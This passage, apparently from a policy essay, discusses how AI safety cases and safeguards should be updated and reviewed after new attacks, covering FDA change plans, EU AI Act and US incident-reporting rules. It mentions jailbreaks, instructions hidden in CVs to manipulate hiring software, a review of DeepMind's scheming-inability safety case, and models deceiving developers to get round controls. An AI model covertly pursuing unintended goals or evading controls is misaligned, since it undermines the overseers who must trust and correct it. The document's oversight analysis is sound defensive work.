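Lee and colleagues also offer a pattern for justifying an update. The developer argues that the system is still acceptably safe because it followed a formal change procedure, the new version does no worse than the old one on safety tests, and the indicators are within preset limits. A record shows who approved the revised case. After a new attack, the comparison with the old version is weak evidence because the old version is now known to be vulnerable. A series of small losses could also pass every comparison, as with Sangfor's 5-point allowance. The developer should therefore also compare each version with the fixed limit T.

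Trials so far give little evidence about frequent updates. The case study by Lee and colleagues used a different pattern, for a pilot in which an AI model replaced one of two people who score bids for government contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, the model and a person were inconsistent in 2.8% of cases, compared with 3.0% for two people. The difference is less than one bid, and the study didn't include an update. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes an automotive system, SMIRK, whose developers combined a safety case with a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. This is closer to what is needed, but a monitor can only detect a change. Lee and colleagues list the automatic revision of arguments and the volume of live evidence among the unsolved problems for leading AI models.

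Indicators also cover only what somebody thought to measure. Gohar and colleagues point out that existing frameworks for continuous assurance need triggers specified in advance and don't handle changes of context. If the imaginary developer had tracked only its text tests, the indicator would not have changed when the image attack appeared.

Outside reviewers can find such gaps, but slowly. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. A central premise was that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers cited the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 as a counterexample, since one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any deception. They also noted that the argument relies on the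 model lacking some abilities that developers deliberately improve, and recommended that the safety case state which observations would invalidate it.

Six reviewers spent about a day a week on this for three months. If new threats had arrived as often as they did at Sangfor, more than 20 threats would have required an update in that time.

### Approving a class of changes in advance

Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application. In its guidance for devices that use AI, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

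Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on new kinds of altered scan, provided the new version finds at least 95% of strokes in a sealed test set and raises false alarms by no more than one percentage point. If a researcher publishes a new attack on scan images, the company can retrain, run the agreed tests and release the update in days. A repair that needs a different type of model, or makes the software unsuitable for some patients, falls outside this plan and may need a new application.

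The FDA doesn't usually need to review changes made solely to strengthen a device's cybersecurity. But retraining a diagnostic model may also change its diagnoses, so a manufacturer couldn't safely rely on that exception.

Developers can build similar limits into the updating software. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a guardrail for language models that permits only seven kinds of edit, such as adding a text pattern or a clause to the safety instructions. Automatic checks reject patterns longer than 160 characters and wording that would unconditionally weaken safety, such as "always comply". The software saves and logs each accepted version with the reason for the change, and completely undoes rejected edits.

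Such limits reduce the damage a bad update can do, but they also rule out some good updates. For example, Cunningham and colleagues couldn't have built their exchange classifier by adding patterns or instructions to a filter, because the classifier has to read the answer as well as the request.

### EU rules on changes and incidents

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* includes among its examples software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps in robot-assisted surgery. Article 15 requires these systems to resist attacks, including inputs designed to cause errors, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Article 72 requires providers to monitor them after sale.

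Most of the high-risk rules don't apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, they will apply to the listed uses from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. They were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October, only the standard on quality management had appeared.

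Once the rules apply, a provider will have to repeat the conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the rules) after any "substantial modification". This means a change that affects compliance and that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment, or any change to the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the outset don't count.

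Suppose a company updates its hiring software to ignore instructions that applicants hide in their CVs. The update probably isn't a substantial modification if it leaves accuracy and fairness within the required limits, but it probably is if it makes the software reject many more applicants with foreign qualifications.

The exception for planned changes resembles the FDA's plans, but it often involves less outside scrutiny because, for most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The Act also exempts systems already on the market when the rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. That could discourage the owner of an old system from making a thorough repair.

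The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives August 2, 2026 as the starting date for the duty to report serious incidents. But the duty covers high-risk systems, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the rules defining those systems have been postponed, so the duty seems to have little practical effect until December 2027. After that, it could directly affect urgent repairs, because a provider must inform the authorities before investigating in a way that alters the system and could hide the cause of the incident.

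For general-purpose models, including large language models, the main duties already apply, and the EU has been able to enforce them since August 2026. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty on providers of models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". The Commission has said that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which may reassure companies that would otherwise avoid recording a known danger.

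Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that reasoning. They must update the report if they have reason to think the reasoning has been seriously undermined, and at least every six months for their most capable models. This comes close to requiring a safety case with a list of defeaters. But the European Parliament notes that following the code, unlike following an official EU standard, doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance.

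### Reporting duties in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers of the largest models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services and publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents but wasn't due to take effect until January 1, 2027.

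| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Little practical effect yet |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Applies to companies that signed it |
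| California | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York | Safety incidents | 72 hours | Due to start in January 2027 |
| FDA medical-device reporting | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed | In force |

A jailbreak that a researcher finds but nobody uses would usually trigger none of these deadlines. California's definition mostly requires a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The required reports can show that a defence has failed, but often too late for a safety case that depends on containing the attack before it does harm.

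In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic promised to notify the US government when it identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, and to share the safeguards it builds in response so that the government can test them independently. It will also take part in the clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities that President Trump established by executive order on June 2, 2026. Anthropic set no deadline for sharing new safeguards, and didn't promise to delay a release until testing was finished or to publish the results.

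### Review by schedule, by trigger or in advance

A regulator, an outside auditor or a company's own safety board can review updates in three ways.

| Method | Can it keep pace with repairs made in hours? | Scrutiny it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Review on a schedule | Yes, if the developer can release updates between reviews | Nobody outside checks an update until the next review |
| Review on a trigger | Only if the review follows the release or is very short | Changes that don't set off the trigger |
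| Advance approval | Yes, for changes within the plan | Reviewers judge the process without seeing the particular update |

Scheduled reviews suit evidence that changes slowly. At Sangfor's rate of one new threat every four days, a yearly review would come after about 90 updates. Auditors could examine only a sample of these, and would need good records to do so. According to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, the consortium's jailbreak benchmark keeps the test data, settings, logs and evaluator version so that an auditor can check a result months later. Regular reviews can also find gradual losses that are too small to notice after any single update.

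Triggered review focuses on the updates that matter most, but someone has to notice and report the trigger. If the developer decides what counts as a significant jailbreak, it can avoid a review by rating the jailbreak as minor. An independent body that receives reports directly, like the one Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, would reduce this problem. A review that has to finish before a fix is released also leaves the vulnerability open for longer. With a two-week review, Sangfor's 16-hour repair would have taken almost 15 days.

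Only advance approval lets reviewers set conditions beforehand and the developer still release a repair within hours. It works best for known attack classes, because reviewers can specify the tests. A new attack class may need a repair that nobody planned, and the agreed tests may not measure whether that repair works. The developer could still use a pre-approved emergency measure, such as switching off image uploads, while reviewers examine the permanent repair.

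Government retesting can restore some of the lost scrutiny if it happens soon after release. Outsiders learn more if the results are public. When CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic reported the favourable verdict but no attack success rates. The testers also need the version that the developer releases, which AISI could not check for GPT-5.5.

A workable arrangement would treat updates that tighten a defence differently from those that loosen it. The developer could release an update that only blocks more requests, within an agreed limit on false positives, and send it to the testers the same day. If the testers found a serious fault within, say, two weeks, the developer would have to withdraw or correct the update. An update that lets more requests through, such as Anthropic's August change to the biology classifier, should normally wait for independent testing. Delaying such an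 update frustrates students and patients, but it doesn't give attackers more time to exploit a known vulnerability.
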